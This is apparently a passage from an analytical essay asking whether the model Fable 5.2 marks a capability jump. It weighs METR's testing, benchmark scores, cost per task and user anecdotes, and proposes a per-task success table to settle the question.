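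METR also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. Mythos is the version without Fable's safety restrictions, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted groups. METR (2026) believes it is "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's strong performance in the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a model-training contest. It had also used that contest to test Mythos 5.1 in September, so at least one task stayed the same between the two generations. However, METR was testing an early snapshot, and it thought even this model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

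Two weeks after the release, Willison was still trying to decide whether Fable 5.2 was another inflection point. He writes that he is getting a great deal done with it, including solving problems he had put off for years, and lists eight releases of two of his projects from the previous three weeks. He thinks that if it is an inflection point, the key feature is that it can build any software he can imagine and clearly describe. He also mentions searching for a mysterious beep in a room full of boxes. A model with access to five microphones located the source to within about 40 centimetres, but he used Opus 5.5 first and then Fable 5.2, so it is unclear from this anecdote what the newer model added.

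Scores on difficult professional work are lower. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, while Opus 5.5, the best model when the benchmark came out on 1 November, scored 12%. The difference is about nine tasks. If each task were pass or fail and the two models' results were treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 11 points, so it could be due to chance. Fable's safety restrictions also lowered its score in some fields. Hong found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, which also leads the ECI, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

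These findings are compatible. The ECI compares models with one another on benchmarks and can register gains that make no difference to a particular user. METR limited its conclusion to tasks whose results are easy to check. Epoch's trial required complete pieces of work that an employer would accept, and a model can improve considerably without meeting that standard. Willison asks whether he can now hand over a kind of work that he couldn't before. Most of his work is software, where he already had models he trusted. As with Opus 4.5, he may only be making fewer corrections, in which case no single job will prove that anything new has become possible.

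Kan and colleagues think opinions about models on social media mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with, because few of the people who post them give it problems hard enough to reach its limits. Willison's remark that Fable 5.2's taste almost exactly matches his own fits that explanation, but his backlog of difficult problems fits it less well, if at all.

Some of the improvement may also come from using more time, money and tokens per task. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that the model leads another combined index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model. As with the games, a fair comparison would give the older model the same budget and push it to use that budget.

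Willison could answer his own question fairly easily. His projects are open source, so every change in those eight releases is public. He could choose the ten hardest problems that Fable 5.2 solved, restore the code to how it was before each fix, and give Fable 5.1 the original requests. Running each request several times would show whether the older model could have done the work too. He should also run Fable 5.2 again, since he would be choosing problems it had already solved.

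### What Anthropic could publish

Anthropic could answer the question for everyone with a table of individual tasks, chosen before the new model had tried any of them. For each task, it would give the number of successes in 20 attempts by Fable 5.1 and by Fable 5.2 with the same harness and budget. Refusals would have a separate count. A few invented rows show how readers could use it:

| Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | What it would mean |
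|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | A step change on this task |
| 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Greater reliability |
| 0 of 20, all refusals | 18 of 20 | Looser restrictions, perhaps with no new ability |
| 1 of 20, but 17 of 20 with four times the tokens | 18 of 20 | Mostly an effect of the budget |
| 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | A loss that the average would hide |

Running Fable 5.2 on 200 tasks, 20 times each, would cost about $106,000 at $26.54 an attempt. That is a lot for a blogger but very little for a company that trains such models. Anthropic may already have much of the data. It gave METR the scores of Mythos 5.1 on 212 benchmarks, and each score summarizes results on individual tasks.

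Secrecy is a more serious obstacle than cost. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. But a list of tasks and success counts needn't reveal how Anthropic trained the model. An outside group such as METR could keep some of the tasks out of future training data by withholding them and publishing only their success counts and a description of each kind of task.

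If the table had dozens of rows like the first one, clustered in a few kinds of work, Willison would have found his inflection point and could say what it consisted of. If most of the changes were like the second row, Fable 5.2 would be an incremental improvement, and its score of 174 would still be correct.
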